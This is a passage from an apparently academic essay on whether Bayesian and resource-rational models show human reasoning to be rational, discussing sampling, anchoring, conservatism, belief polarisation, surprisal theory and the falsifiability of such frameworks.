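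This changes what the ideal explains, though. In Anderson's method, the theorist explains an answer by showing that it is the best one to give. If each person answers from a single draw, the posterior explains how often each answer occurs in the group, but a person who gives the least probable answer has not given the best one. To call that person rational, the modeller needs a further argument that stopping after one draw is sensible, such as Vul and colleagues' argument based on the time draws take.

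Matching can also arise without Bayesian learning. According to the blog post *I was of three minds, / Like a tree* (2011), learners who repeat what has been rewarded, or who keep and discard ideas by a process like natural selection, can end up with the same distribution of answers. A group-level match therefore does not distinguish these learners from a Bayesian who samples. Evidence about individuals is more useful, such as the patterns of seven answers in the sorting task or the point at which each learner gets a misleading object right.

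### When approximating is also too hard

Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij raised a more basic difficulty in 2011. As Vul and colleagues summarise it, even adequately approximating the solutions to intractable problems of this kind takes an infeasible amount of computing, so Bayesian modellers cannot ignore the algorithmic level.

A simple way to sample from a posterior is to pick a hypothesis from the prior, imagine what data it would produce, and keep it only if the imagined data match the real data. If the real data had a one-in-a-million chance beforehand, this takes about a million attempts for each hypothesis kept. Cleverer methods waste less effort but can still take a lot of computation. Sanborn and colleagues also tried Gibbs sampling, which reconsiders the objects one at a time and places each at random, with probabilities that depend on where the others are. For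 a toy problem with a few objects, they ran it for 101,000 rounds, discarded the first 1,000 to let the method settle, and then kept every tenth round.

Vul and colleagues claim that one draw is nearly as good as exact inference, but their calculations assume that people can draw from the correct posterior, which may be the hard part of a large problem. A particle filter with one particle takes little computation, but particle filters are guaranteed to approach the ideal only as the number of particles grows. If the early objects are unrepresentative, a one-particle filter can form a poor grouping and never abandon it. An algorithm that is certain to come close to the ideal may therefore need more computation than a brain can do.

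A defender can reply that people do not have to solve every problem a modeller can write down, and that the problems they do meet may have a structure that lets a method that needs little computation work well. This reply is reasonable, but it commits the modeller to saying which problems those are and showing that the proposed algorithm does well on them. Researchers can check this for small problems. Sanborn and colleagues calculated the exact posterior for a toy problem and found that 100 particles came very close to it. They cannot do the same for the everyday problems that made approximation necessary, because those are too large for exact inference.

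### What makes a process an approximation?

In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, the philosopher Arnon Levy doubts that people would be approximating Bayesian inference just because they used a few random draws. He suggests that when we properly call something an approximation, at least one of two conditions usually holds: someone is trying to solve a problem with less work than the exact method takes, or the method comes close to the exact answer. Both are true of a physicist who simulates the orbits of several planets because she cannot solve the equations. She knows what she is trying to calculate, and by running the simulation for longer she can get as close as she likes.

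Levy argues that neither condition usually holds for the mind. People who judge whether a tower of blocks will fall are not deliberately economising on a Bayesian calculation. They don't come close to carrying one out either, since the modellers of that task estimate that people imagine the scene between three and seven times, far fewer than any physicist would accept. According to Levy, modellers take algorithms that count as approximations in engineering, where they run for long enough, and still call them approximations when they attribute only a few steps to people. He argues that a mind running those few steps is not thereby approximating anything and "simply works as it does".

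He also points out that people commit the conjunction fallacy about the towers, rating a collapse that leaves the red blocks in front of the blue ones as more probable than a collapse of any kind. Some modellers explain this by proposing that people simulate only part of the scene. Levy says that even if they are right, the result is still a fallacy, and the explanation does not show that people meet the Bayesian standard. Levy (2025) extends the argument in *Approximating Bayes?*. He examines three ways of understanding the claim that the mind approximates one computation by executing another, and finds problems with each. He thinks these problems undermine the practice of starting with the ideal and working down to the process.

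The condition about deliberate effort fits unconscious mental processes poorly, so a defender will probably rely on closeness. Whether a few draws come close enough depends on what the person is using them for. A single draw is a very poor estimate of a probability of 0.7, because it can only be 0 or 1, but using it to choose between two answers lowers accuracy by only 12 percentage points. A modeller who says that people approximate the ideal therefore has to specify the task and how much error is acceptable.

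Another possible reply is that a process approximates an ideal if running more of the same process would bring its answers to the ideal. A particle filter meets this condition, because adding particles brings it to the exact posterior. Anderson's shortcut does not, because it puts each object in the most probable cluster and has no equivalent of particles to add. The condition can also be tested in people. If they answer from a few draws, more time and better incentives should move their answers towards the ideal, as higher stakes seem to do in the matching experiments. With enough draws, the Bayesian sampler stops committing the conjunction fallacy. If people kept choosing the feminist bank teller even with every reason to keep thinking, they would not be running a slow approximation to Bayes' rule, because their process would be converging on a different answer.

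## Adding limits and costs of thinking

A person who answers after imagining three cases could usually get closer to the Bayesian ideal by imagining thirty. That may not be worth doing, because time and attention spent on one question are not available for the next. A defender of the Bayesian approach can therefore revise the ideal to account for the time and attention that thinking takes. Someone who stops after three cases may then be doing as well as anyone could with a human brain, and the new ideal would predict the gap between their answers and exact Bayesian inference.

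### The best use of a limited mind

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a theory of rational choice has to allow for the limits of the person choosing. Computer scientists later made the idea exact. They call a program bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program that the machine can run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this standard to people:

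best algorithm = the h in H with the largest E[payoff of h] − E[cost of h]

H is the set of algorithms a person's brain can run, and E is the average over what might happen. The payoff measures how good the answer or decision produced by the algorithm h is. The cost depends on how much time, memory and attention h uses, and what else the person could have done with them. If the cost were zero and H contained every algorithm, the best one would give the same answers as exact Bayesian inference, so the older ideal is a special case.

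Finding the best algorithm looks harder than solving the original problem. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and practice have mostly done this already, leaving people with simple rules that work well. Their proposal should therefore hold best for familiar tasks in which mistakes matter. They list new environments, and rare situations where performance matters little, as difficult cases.

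The method has five steps:

1. Describe the problem that people are solving and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a class of algorithms that the mind might use to approximate this solution, along with what they cost and how much accuracy is worth.
3. Find the algorithm in the class that makes the best trade between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with the data.
5. If they differ significantly, revise the problem or the limits and go round again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

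Anderson simply told modellers to iterate after a failed prediction. Lieder and Griffiths say a modeller can stop when the predictions are accurate enough, or when the modeller has sensibly included all the relevant limits. In the second case, people may still depart substantially from the predictions, and the modeller can conclude that people do not make the best use of their resources. Some studies have found this. When people earn points for judging quickly and accurately whether more dots are moving left or right, they gather more evidence than the best policy would. In a planning task, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, but their choices agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time.

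Stopping because the predictions fit gives less protection against a wrong model. A modeller whose predictions miss will look for another limit, but nothing in the method tells them to keep looking once the predictions fit. After enough rounds, a wrong set of limits may fit by luck.

But the method can also lead to discoveries. Lieder and his colleagues wrote a program that searches for the best strategy in a game where people choose between gambles and must click to reveal each possible payoff. For games where the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the rest, the program found a strategy that nobody had described before, which is to check only the payoffs for the most likely outcome and take the first gamble that looks good enough. A follow-up experiment confirmed that people use this strategy in the problems where it is best. This is much better evidence than a fit to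 an already known anomaly, because the model wasn't built to fit the behaviour.

### What a draw costs

In the previous section's sampling example, A has a posterior probability of 0.7 and a person gives the majority answer from a few draws. This example can show how much freedom the extra term gives a modeller. Suppose a right answer earns 100 points and each draw takes time worth 1.2 points. The table gives the result for these values, and the result if the prize doubles and the time is worth the same.

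| Draws | Answers A | Is right | Average points after costs, prize of 100 | Average points after costs, prize of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58.0% | 56.8 | 114.8 |
| 3 | 78% | 61.4% | 57.8 | 119.1 |
| 5 | 84% | 63.5% | 57.5 | 121.0 |
| 7 | 87% | 65.0% | 56.6 | 121.5 |
| 9 | 90% | 66.0% | 55.2 | 121.3 |

With a prize of 100, three draws are best. A person who answers A 78% of the time is then behaving ideally, whereas under the old standard the ideal was to answer A every time.

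On its own this explains very little, because any odd number of draws is best at some cost. (An even number can produce a tie, so the last draw is wasted.) One draw is best if each costs more than about 1.7 points, three if each costs between 1.1 and 1.7, and five if each costs between 0.7 and 1.1. A modeller who sees people answer A 78% of the time can infer the cost from their behaviour.

The higher prize provides a test. If a draw still costs 1.2 points, seven draws become best and people should answer A 87% of the time. The original behaviour only shows that the cost is between 1.1 and 1.7 points, but the new prediction is 84% or 87% for nearly all of that range and 90% for the lowest values. If people stay at 78%, no fixed cost per draw fits both results. The modeller could still claim that draws cost more when the prize goes up, but would need separate evidence for it.

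One complication is that the differences in points are small. With a prize of 100, a person who takes five draws instead of three loses only 0.3 points and would hardly notice. Lieder and Griffiths accept that when many mechanisms perform almost equally well, adaptation need not produce the best one. Even with the higher prize, a person who stays at three draws loses 2.4 points out of about 120. So people could earn close to the ideal amount while choosing in ways that are far from ideal, and a modeller has to decide beforehand whether the theory is about earnings or choices.

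The best number of draws in the example is also tuned to a probability of 0.7, which a real person would not know in advance. They would need a policy that works well on average over many questions. Vul and colleagues calculated such a policy and found that a single draw is best if acting on a decision takes at most three times as long as imagining one case. The theory also predicts that higher stakes move people away from posterior matching.

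### Anchoring as stopping early

In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. People then estimated the percentage. Their estimates were higher when the wheel had landed on a high number, although people could see that the number was random. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an initial value, the anchor, and adjust away from it, but not far enough.

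Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, treat anchoring as sampling that stops early. In their model, a person repeatedly considers a small change to the current estimate and accepts or rejects it partly at random, favouring changes that lead to more probable values. After enough steps, the estimate would be right on average and the anchor would no longer matter. But each step takes time, so the best number of steps minimises the expected cost of time plus the expected cost of error.

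A simplified version shows why some bias remains. Suppose someone starts 20 minutes away from the right answer, and each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The person loses 1 point for each step and 1 point for each minute of error left at the end. The first step removes 4 minutes of error, so it is worth taking. The seventh removes slightly more than 1 minute and the eighth would remove less than 1, so the person should stop after seven, with an error of 4.2 minutes. If each minute of error loses 2 points instead, the person should take ten steps, which leaves an error of 2.1 minutes. If each step loses 2 points and each minute of error loses 1, the person should stop after four, with an error of 8.2 minutes.

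So anchoring should shrink when errors have worse consequences and grow when time is more valuable. Time pressure, alcohol and a second task that occupies the mind all make people adjust less, as the model predicts. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that the grogginess people feel when woken at night does not magnify the bias, which is less favourable to the model. Grogginess may not affect the capacity that adjustment uses, but a defender of the model would have to show that.

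Experiments with payment were a more serious problem for the account. Paying people for accuracy reduced the bias when they supplied their own anchor, as when Americans estimated the boiling point of water on Mount Everest by starting from 212°F, but it usually made no difference when the experimenter supplied the anchor. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich concluded that people adjust only from their own anchors, and that anchors supplied by someone else work through some other process. Later experiments by Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson suggested that payment increases adjustment from both kinds of anchor, but only if people know whether to adjust up or down.

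*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that tested the predictions about cost. Participants saw a bus timetable and the time at which a commuter reached the stop, and predicted when he would leave. They first saw ten examples of earlier departures, which let the experimenters control what participants knew about the buses. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. Depending on the condition, participants lost 30 points for every second they took, 10 points for every unit of error, both, or neither. The first experiment gave no anchor. In the second, participants first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time, which was either early or late. The analysis included 24 of the 30 people recruited for the first experiment and 43 of the 60 recruited for the second, where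 most of those excluded had misunderstood the task.

The given anchors shifted people's predictions, which averaged a delay of 12.1 minutes after a late anchor and 10.0 after an early one. The table shows how far people moved from the anchor towards the actual departure time, as a share of the distance between the two.

| What cost points | Adjustment from own anchor | Adjustment from given anchor |
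|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Errors and time | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Penalties for error increased adjustment in both experiments, and penalties for time reduced it. This contradicts the older finding about given anchors, at least for this task. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* similarly suggests that an anchor can lose its influence when people's decisions have real consequences.

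The percentages themselves are harder to interpret, because even someone with unlimited time to think could not predict exactly when a bus will leave. The best guess is often in the middle, too late for prompt buses and too early for delayed ones. An adjustment of 44% therefore does not mean that people stopped less than halfway through their thinking. The differences between conditions are better evidence, since people had the same kind of information in all four.

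The ideal also differs from what people did in the third row. When errors carry no penalty and every second loses 30 points, the best policy is to answer with the anchor immediately, an adjustment of zero. People still moved a fifth or a quarter of the way. They may have wanted to be right, but then the payoff in the formula includes something the points do not measure.

Lieder and colleagues note that, because they used only two levels of each cost, their results cannot show whether people adjust their effort gradually, as the model requires, or just switch between a fast way of estimating and a slow one. There is also a tension with their earlier paper, which listed payment's different effects on own and given anchors among ten findings that the 2017 model explains. Both claims can be true, because the model's predictions depend on what people know about the quantity. But if the model can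 fit both an effect of payment and the absence of one, neither result tests it much unless the experimenter separately establishes what people know, as in the bus experiments.

### Conservatism as limited computation

People who revise their beliefs too slowly may also be saving effort. *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) uses information theory to derive the best way to revise beliefs when both data and computing capacity are scarce. Zhu and Griffiths find that the two limits interact, so someone with little computing capacity may not make full use of new data. The rule they derive gives too little weight to the likelihood of new evidence, a bias known as conservatism.

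A simple calculation shows how a cost of computing can have this effect. Bayes' rule turns out to be the solution to a balancing problem: choose the beliefs that fit the data as well as possible, minus a penalty for how far they have moved from the prior, with both measured in units of information. Now suppose that moving away from the prior also takes mental work, which multiplies the penalty by 1 + c. The best beliefs are then

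posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(1/(1+c))

With c = 0, this is Bayes' rule. The exponent is one half with c = 1 and one fifth with c = 4, which are the two ends of the range Edwards estimated.

The exponent here is derived from the effort of thinking and does not merely describe how slowly people revise their beliefs, so it should change when that effort changes. People with more time or fewer distractions should be less conservative, and people who have to remember a list of words while weighing the evidence should be more conservative. If conservatism stayed the same across these conditions, limited computation would be a poor explanation for it.

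A single fixed cost fits Phillips and Edwards' finding that the shortfall does not depend on the prior or grow with more data, but not their finding that it shrinks when each observation is less informative. Like any fixed exponent below one, it also cannot predict that people will infer too much from weak evidence. The cost of computing may well be part of the explanation, but something else has to account for people inferring too much.

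Zhu and Griffiths add that their rule matches the predictions of several theories of cognitive process, especially those in which people approximate Bayesian inference. This helps defenders of Bayesian models, but it also means that evidence for the rule would not show which process people use.

### Moving the wrong way

The limits discussed so far make people revise their beliefs in the right direction but by too little. Evidence against a belief has a likelihood ratio below one. Raising that ratio to a power between zero and one brings it closer to one but never past it, so a person with almost no computing capacity would hardly change their belief. Someone who adjusts from an anchor and stops early ends up part of the way to the right answer. Random draws can occasionally mislead a person, but not in the same direction every time.

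In a commentary published alongside Lieder and Griffiths' article, Eric Mandelbaum and three colleagues describe cases in which people reliably move in the opposite direction, such as belief polarisation. In a 1975 experiment, Batson showed people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God a made-up news report about newly discovered letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted to fraud. Believers who dismissed the report did not change their minds, but those who accepted it became more convinced that Jesus was the Son of God.

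Some Bayesian models do produce milder forms of polarisation, in which people who receive unwelcome evidence conclude that its source is unreliable. Mandelbaum and colleagues reply that this cannot explain Batson's result, because the people who became more convinced were the ones who believed the report. It also cannot explain why the faith of the cult members described by Leon Festinger and colleagues grew after the world failed to end on the date they had predicted, since they saw this for themselves and had no source to distrust. Lieder and Griffiths respond by citing two published models of polarisation, one of which Mandelbaum and colleagues had already considered.

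To treat Batson's believers as ideal reasoners, a modeller would have to say that they thought such letters more likely to turn up if Jesus was divine than if he was not. A few might think so, perhaps because they expect God to test their faith. An experimenter could ask them before showing them the report. Unless they gave such an answer, the anomaly would remain, and the theory that people defend beliefs that matter to their identity would explain it more simply.

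The other case is the size-weight illusion. When people lift a large box and a small box of equal weight, the small one feels heavier. People expect larger things to be heavier, so a Bayesian who was unsure about the weights should lean towards judging the large box heavier. In a newer version, box A weighs 250 grams, and boxes B and C weigh 30 grams each. People who lift A alone, and then all three in a stack, report that A alone feels heavier. Mandelbaum and colleagues argue that no reasoning could lead to this conclusion, because a group of boxes cannot weigh less than one of its members.

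Lieder and Griffiths offer a model in which people judge weight by estimating an object's volume and density, both imperfectly, and multiplying the two. People's prior favours middling volumes and densities, so each estimate is pulled towards the middle. They will therefore overestimate the volume of a single box and the density of the stack, which is low because B and C are so light.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Volume is measured in boxes and density in grams per box. Box A has a volume of 1 and a density of 250, and the stack has a volume of 3 and a density of about 103. Suppose the prior is centred on a volume of 2 and a density of 150, and pulls volume estimates three quarters of the way to its centre and density estimates one quarter of the way. A then seems to weigh 1.75 × 225, or about 394 grams, and the stack 2.25 × 115, or about 259, so the illusion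 appears because A seems heavier than the stack.

If the pulls are the other way round, A seems to weigh about 219 grams and the stack about 380, and there is no illusion. The model therefore produces the illusion only if people are much less certain about volume than about density. This assumption is surprising, because people can see how many boxes there are but have to work out the density from what they feel. It may be correct, but checking it would require measuring how precisely people judge each quantity.

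This answer also makes no use of limited resources. It changes the problem people are solving and leaves out their knowledge that the stack contains A. An ideal reasoner who used that fact could never judge the stack to be lighter than A. So the model shows that Bayesian calculations inside the perceptual system could produce the illusion, but not that the judgement is a good one given everything the person knows.

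### Errors that limits do not explain

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, in another of the commentaries, call resource rationality a "strategic retreat" from the claim that people are optimal. They point out that in one sense it cannot be false, because everything the brain does is subject to whatever limits the brain has. They think any more definite version is false. They cite drunk driving, the hundreds of people who have died taking selfies, and parachutists who forgot to pull the ripcord. People can also recognise hundreds of faces from school decades later but forget where they parked three hours ago.

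They also mention a memory technique in which people imagine placing the things they want to remember along a familiar route. With practice, it lets ordinary people remember far more than usual. This is a good reason not to treat a poor memory as a fixed limit. If the same brain can run a better algorithm, that algorithm belongs in H, and the theorist has to show that learning or using it takes more effort than it is worth.

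Lieder and Griffiths reply that individual mistakes prove little, because the best algorithm is the one that does best on average over the situations a person meets. They are right, since a person who takes the ideal three draws in the sampling example is still wrong 39% of the time. But individual successes also prove little, so a claim that people's habits are the best on average needs evidence from a wide range of situations. For drunk driving, someone would have to weigh the effort of thinking longer against the harm from crashes, and it is hard to imagine that comparison justifying the driver's decision.

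Lieder and Griffiths agree that limited brain capacity does not by itself explain lapses of memory. They suggest that human memory may be better suited to problems that mattered during evolution, such as finding one's way and dealing with other people, than to ten-digit numbers. That is plausible, but it replaces an environment that researchers can measure with one that they mostly cannot. Anderson and Schooler could count words in newspaper headlines to learn what memory has to cope with, but nobody can do the same for the Stone Age.

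They also reply that they never meant to prove people rational. They use the assumption that people make the best use of their resources to generate hypotheses about mental processes, and its success would show only that it is useful. This protects the method from Davis and Marcus's criticism, since an assumption can be useful even if it is false. But then a defender cannot treat a successful model as evidence that anchoring or conservatism is rational, as some of the work on anchoring does. That conclusion requires the limits in the model to be the ones people really have.

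### Which limits may a theorist assume?

Lieder and Griffiths count up to three things a modeller can vary in a traditional rational model: the prior, the data people have seen, and the payoffs. Resource-rational analysis adds the available computations and their costs. Several commentators wanted rules about which computations and costs a modeller may assume.

Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that modellers choose a different limit for each topic. Models of decisions limit time, models of memory limit storage, models of reasoning limit the number of variables, and models of language limit the effort of speaking. They warn that this invites overfitting and "just-so" theorizing. They propose using the same limit everywhere, the amount of information that a mental channel can carry. In their account of visual memory, a person who looks at a picture is sending a message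 to their future self. If the channel has a high capacity, the person will later remember fine details. Otherwise, they will remember only the gist, such as that a boy was eating an apple. Once a modeller has fixed the capacity and how much each kind of error matters, the theory determines which details to keep.

Cvetomir Dimov proposes to take the limits from a cognitive architecture, a single computer model of the whole mind that researchers refine against many experiments. The best developed is John Anderson's ACT-R, which has accounted for behaviour in hundreds of tasks, from learning languages to driving. A modeller who borrows the speed of memory retrieval from ACT-R cannot adjust it to fit one awkward result without spoiling the fit elsewhere. Dimov also suggests assuming that people are optimal and asking which limits would make their behaviour optimal. This could be a good way to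 find candidate limits, but limits found this way cannot also be evidence that people are optimal.

Lieder and Griffiths welcome both proposals in part. They think that channel capacity is a good way to describe limits on what people can represent, but that people are also limited in how much they can compute with a representation, and that running out of time differs from running out of memory. They deny that their method lets modellers assume whatever they like, because it requires modellers to ground the limits in evidence or test them.

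According to the original article, modellers should ideally measure limits independently, for example by testing working memory or recording how fast nerve cells can fire. If they have to estimate a limit from the behaviour they are explaining, they should judge the model by how well it predicts other findings and test the assumed limit in further research. Lieder and Griffiths call the freedom to revise limits after seeing the data "a double-edged sword". They admit that in practice uncertainty about people's real limits can make these models hard to refute.

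Children provide one way to follow this advice, because their limits change with age in ways that researchers can measure. Until somewhere between 8 and 12, children are often poor at combining what they see with what they have learned to expect, and some researchers concluded that young children cannot do the computation at all. But Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin report that children of 6 and 7 combine the two as well as adults do when the task is simpler. The error went away when the experimenters reduced the demand on a limited resource, which is the kind of evidence needed to attribute the error to that limit.

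The same approach would work for the cost of a draw. An experimenter could time how long people take to imagine one case of a plate falling or a bus arriving, pay them by the minute so that the time has a known price, and calculate how many cases they should imagine before answering. The modeller could then no longer adjust the cost, and a person who answered A 78% of the time when the calculation gave 87% would be an anomaly for the new ideal too.

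## Whether any wrong ideal could be saved in the same way

Defenders have kept the Bayesian ideal by adding assumptions such as an unusual prior, a process that bases answers on a few samples, or a penalty for mental effort. Good evidence supports some of these additions. But if similar additions would have made a wrong ideal fit the data just as well, the fit is only weak evidence that the Bayesian ideal is right.

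### A process for every ideal

Write ideal(x) for the response that a theory calls ideal in situation x, and actual(x) for the response people give. For any theory and any behaviour, some process turns one into the other:

process(x, ideal(x)) = actual(x)

Any wrong ideal could be saved in the same way, because a lower-level process could always ignore the ideal response and look up the actual one in a table. Nobody would propose such a table as a psychological theory, but it shows that some process that fits the data always exists. The probability that one exists is 1 whether the ideal is correct or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Learning that "some lower-level process" explains a misfit should therefore not change anyone's confidence in the ideal.

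A defender has to make the narrower claim that a particular process, which people really have, produces the misfit. But even an appeal to a particular process can rescue a wrong ideal. In an imaginary town, everyone reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. A psychologist arrives who wrongly thinks that a good reasoner judges only how well each hypothesis explains the evidence and ignores base rates, which are how common each possibility is to begin with. She gives the townspeople versions of the cab problem in which the witness is right 80% of the time and says that the cab was Blue.

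| Share of cabs that are Blue | Her ideal answer | The townspeople's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | 41% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 85% | 80% | 96% |

Her ideal fails in two rows out of three, but she keeps it. She proposes that people first work out the ideal answer, and that a correction process in memory then pulls it towards what comes to mind most easily, which is usually what is common. The process multiplies the odds by the ratio of Blue cabs to Green ones. In the first row this turns odds of 4 to 1 into 0.71 to 1, or 41%.

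Her model now fits every row and will fit any witness or city she tries, because an ideal without base rates plus a process that puts them back gives Bayes' rule. The model is misidealised, meaning that its simplified picture is wrong about what drives the behaviour, not merely incomplete. Yet she can defend it with the familiar replies that her ideal belongs to the computational level, that a correct ideal should misfit a little, and that common things quite plausibly come to mind easily.

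It looks suspicious that the process in her rescue has to look up the base rate for itself. A process that received only the ideal answer could not turn 80% into 41% in one row and 96% in another. If an ideal gives the same answer in two situations and people reliably give different ones, the process must use information that the ideal ignores. That does not prove the ideal wrong. For example, the order in which people see objects affects how they sort them, although it makes no difference to the ideal, and a model of a learner who keeps only one grouping in mind explains this well. But when a good reasoner would want the extra information, it probably belongs in the ideal.

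### What makes friction a fair excuse

Physicists also leave things out. They say that a moving object keeps its speed unless a force acts on it, although every real object sliding across a floor slows down. A puck pushed at 2 metres per second across a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.1 stops after about 2 metres. Physicists explain this by friction. A rival could claim that objects naturally stop at once, and that a "carrying process" keeps the puck moving for 2 metres. Nobody can choose between these theories by watching one puck on one floor, because each combines an ideal with a correction that makes it fit the result perfectly.

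Changing the floor favours the physicist's ideal over the rival's. With a coefficient of friction of 0.01 the puck travels about 20 metres, and with 0.001 about 200. The puck's behaviour approaches the physicist's ideal as the experimenter reduces friction, which the ideal leaves out. The rival has to say that the carrying process grows stronger as there is less to interfere with the puck. Physicists can also measure friction separately, for example from the force needed to keep a block sliding, so they don't have to infer it from the stopping distance they want to explain.

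Sound idealisation and misidealisation can look the same within a single data set. The data determine how responses depend on situations, but not which part of that relation belongs to the ideal and which to the correction. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the omitted factor or measure it separately. In the town, she could give people more time and a pencil. If they sometimes forget the base rate when they are in a hurry, extra time will move their answers away from her ideal, and distraction will move them towards it. If the ideal is sound and people fail to reach it because thinking is hard, these effects should be reversed.

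Another useful check is whether the correction makes people better or worse at the task. In the first row, a townsperson who has to name the more probable company says Green and is right 59% of the time, while the psychologist's ideal reasoner says Blue and is right 41% of the time. The correction is supposed to represent a limitation, so it is odd that it makes people's answers more accurate.

In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defines a constraint as any psychological factor that hampers performance on a given task in a given environment. This definition is so broad that everyone counts as doing the best they can given their constraints, and Fleig-Goldstein accepts that this makes the claim that people are resource-rational unfalsifiable. He thinks this is an advantage, because only claims about which constraints people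 have can now be wrong. The psychologist's correction process would not count as a constraint, since it improves performance. But she could still avoid refutation by changing the goal she attributes to the townspeople. If they were trying only to report how well the evidence fits each company, using base rates would make their answers worse. The definition rules out this move only if something other than their answers determines what they are trying to do.

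Fleig-Goldstein also argues for starting with a demanding ideal. A single clear departure can refute the hypothesis that people are ideally rational, but no amount of good reasoning can refute the hypothesis that they are not, because they might slip up tomorrow. A researcher who assumes rationality until a counterexample appears will therefore settle on the truth either way, while one who always denies it will remain wrong if it is true. This seems right, but it applies equally to any other exact hypothesis. "Everyone ignores base rates" is just as easy to refute, so the argument gives no reason to start with Bayes in particular.

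### A proof about reading times

The psychologist's trick is not confined to invented towns. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proves that it works for a well-known theory of reading. According to surprisal theory, a word is harder to process the less probable it was, given the words before it:

difficulty = −a × log P(word | earlier words) + b

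Here a is a positive constant, and b may depend on the earlier words but not on the word itself. The probabilities come from a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word.

Suppose that only three words could come next, and that their difficulties are 1, 2 and 3. Raising *e* to minus each difficulty gives 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, and dividing these by their total gives the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41, which differ from the original difficulties only by a constant, 0.59. The same method works for any other difficulties. Cotterell needs only a mild condition, which holds if the effort of finishing a sentence does not grow without limit as the sentence gets longer. So for any pattern of difficulty that meets this condition, there is a language model that makes surprisal theory true.

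Supporters can answer that surprisal theory belongs to Marr's computational level and that the choice of language model is a detail at a lower level. Cotterell replies that they still have to say what the language model represents. If it represents the reader's own expectations, and reading times are the only evidence about those expectations, the theory can fit any pattern of reading times.

For about two decades, researchers avoided the problem by assuming that readers' expectations match the statistics of written text. This made the theory testable, because models that predict text better should then predict reading times better. They did for a while, but in 2023 Oh and Schuler found that beyond a certain size, models that predicted text better predicted reading times worse. Later work found the same pattern in four families of language model and four sets of reading data.

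One response was to train a language model on reading times. Yoshida and colleagues did this with garden-path sentences, which lead readers to misunderstand the structure at first, and the trained model reproduced difficulties that ordinary models underestimate. It still missed some effects that seem to depend on memory, so in practice this method cannot reproduce every pattern. Michael Hahn and colleagues used a better approach. They worked out which earlier words a reader with limited memory should keep, predicted where readers would struggle with clauses nested inside one another, and confirmed the predictions in three experiments. Cotterell notes that their account is still only partly grounded, because the theory of forgetting had its own justification but the language model it relied on did not.

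Cotterell also considers the reply that readers make the best predictions they can with limited resources. He welcomes it, provided that someone lists the limits and justifies them without using reading times. If nobody does, theorists can fit anything by adjusting the limits instead of the language model.

### Every theory can be protected

Griffiths and colleagues point out that suitable adjustments elsewhere can save any empirical hypothesis, an observation they credit to the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem. Experimenters always test a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and much else. If the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. A Bayesian who attributes a model's poor fit to memory is therefore in the same position as a chemist who attributes a failed prediction to an impure sample.

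From this they distinguish models from frameworks. A model makes specific assumptions about a specific phenomenon, and evidence can refute it as far as evidence can refute anything. A framework is a general perspective and a set of tools for building models. They do not think anyone can falsify the Bayesian framework directly, any more than the germ theory of disease or quantum mechanics. Scientists should judge a framework by whether it is productive, meaning that its models make new predictions that experiments then confirm. The models of an unproductive framework are "continually in need of ad hoc patching".

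They take this standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who described science as a contest between research programmes. Each programme has a hard core that its members agree not to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when predictions fail. Such changes are normal, and the programme is progressive if they keep leading to new facts and degenerating if they only account for past failures. Crupi and Calzavarini suggest that Anderson's six steps come very close to what Lakatos called a positive heuristic, a programme's instructions for changing the belt.

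This standard is a good answer to the complaint that Bayesian models can be patched, since all models can be. The psychologist in the town could not meet it, because her correction process makes no predictions beyond those of Bayes' rule alone. The standard gives mixed results when applied to real work. The rarity assumption in the selection task led to a successful new prediction about what people do when even numbers are common, but the later change to the rule for choosing cards came after a result that was awkward for the model.

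This answer, however, protects only the claim that probability theory is a useful set of tools for building models of the mind. The separate claim that people's reasoning is roughly Bayesian can still be refuted. Griffiths and colleagues accept this, since they say they would worry about falsifiability if the framework asserted that people are optimal. A defender who makes a claim about people has to count the failed models against it as well as the successful ones for it.

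### What the levels add

Even if every science has Duhem's problem, Marr's levels change what a defender has to supply. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers saved the theory of gravity by proposing a planet of a certain mass in a certain place, and they found Neptune. They tried the same move for Mercury, but never found the planet they proposed, Vulcan. A proposal that people use "some approximate algorithm" can't fail in this way because it doesn't specify anything to look for.

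Marr's levels make it look sensible for a theorist to blame a failure on an unnamed cause, which would look evasive in most sciences. One researcher works out the ideal and leaves the process to others, who take the ideal as given. As Crupi and Calzavarini point out, Griffiths and two colleagues wrote in another 2012 paper that whatever the processes turn out to be, they need to approximate the solution to the computational problem. If both sides work this way, neither is responsible for checking whether the ideal was wrong.

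Marr's levels also affect which rivals a model is compared with. According to Crupi and Calzavarini, many Bayesians use "computational model" and "rational model" interchangeably. In a 2009 study of how people learn causes, Griffiths and Tenenbaum said that because they wanted a computational-level account, they would mostly compare it with other rational models. This leaves out functions that describe what people compute but are not ideal, such as Bayes' rule with an exponent of one half. These functions may be the ideal's strongest competitors.

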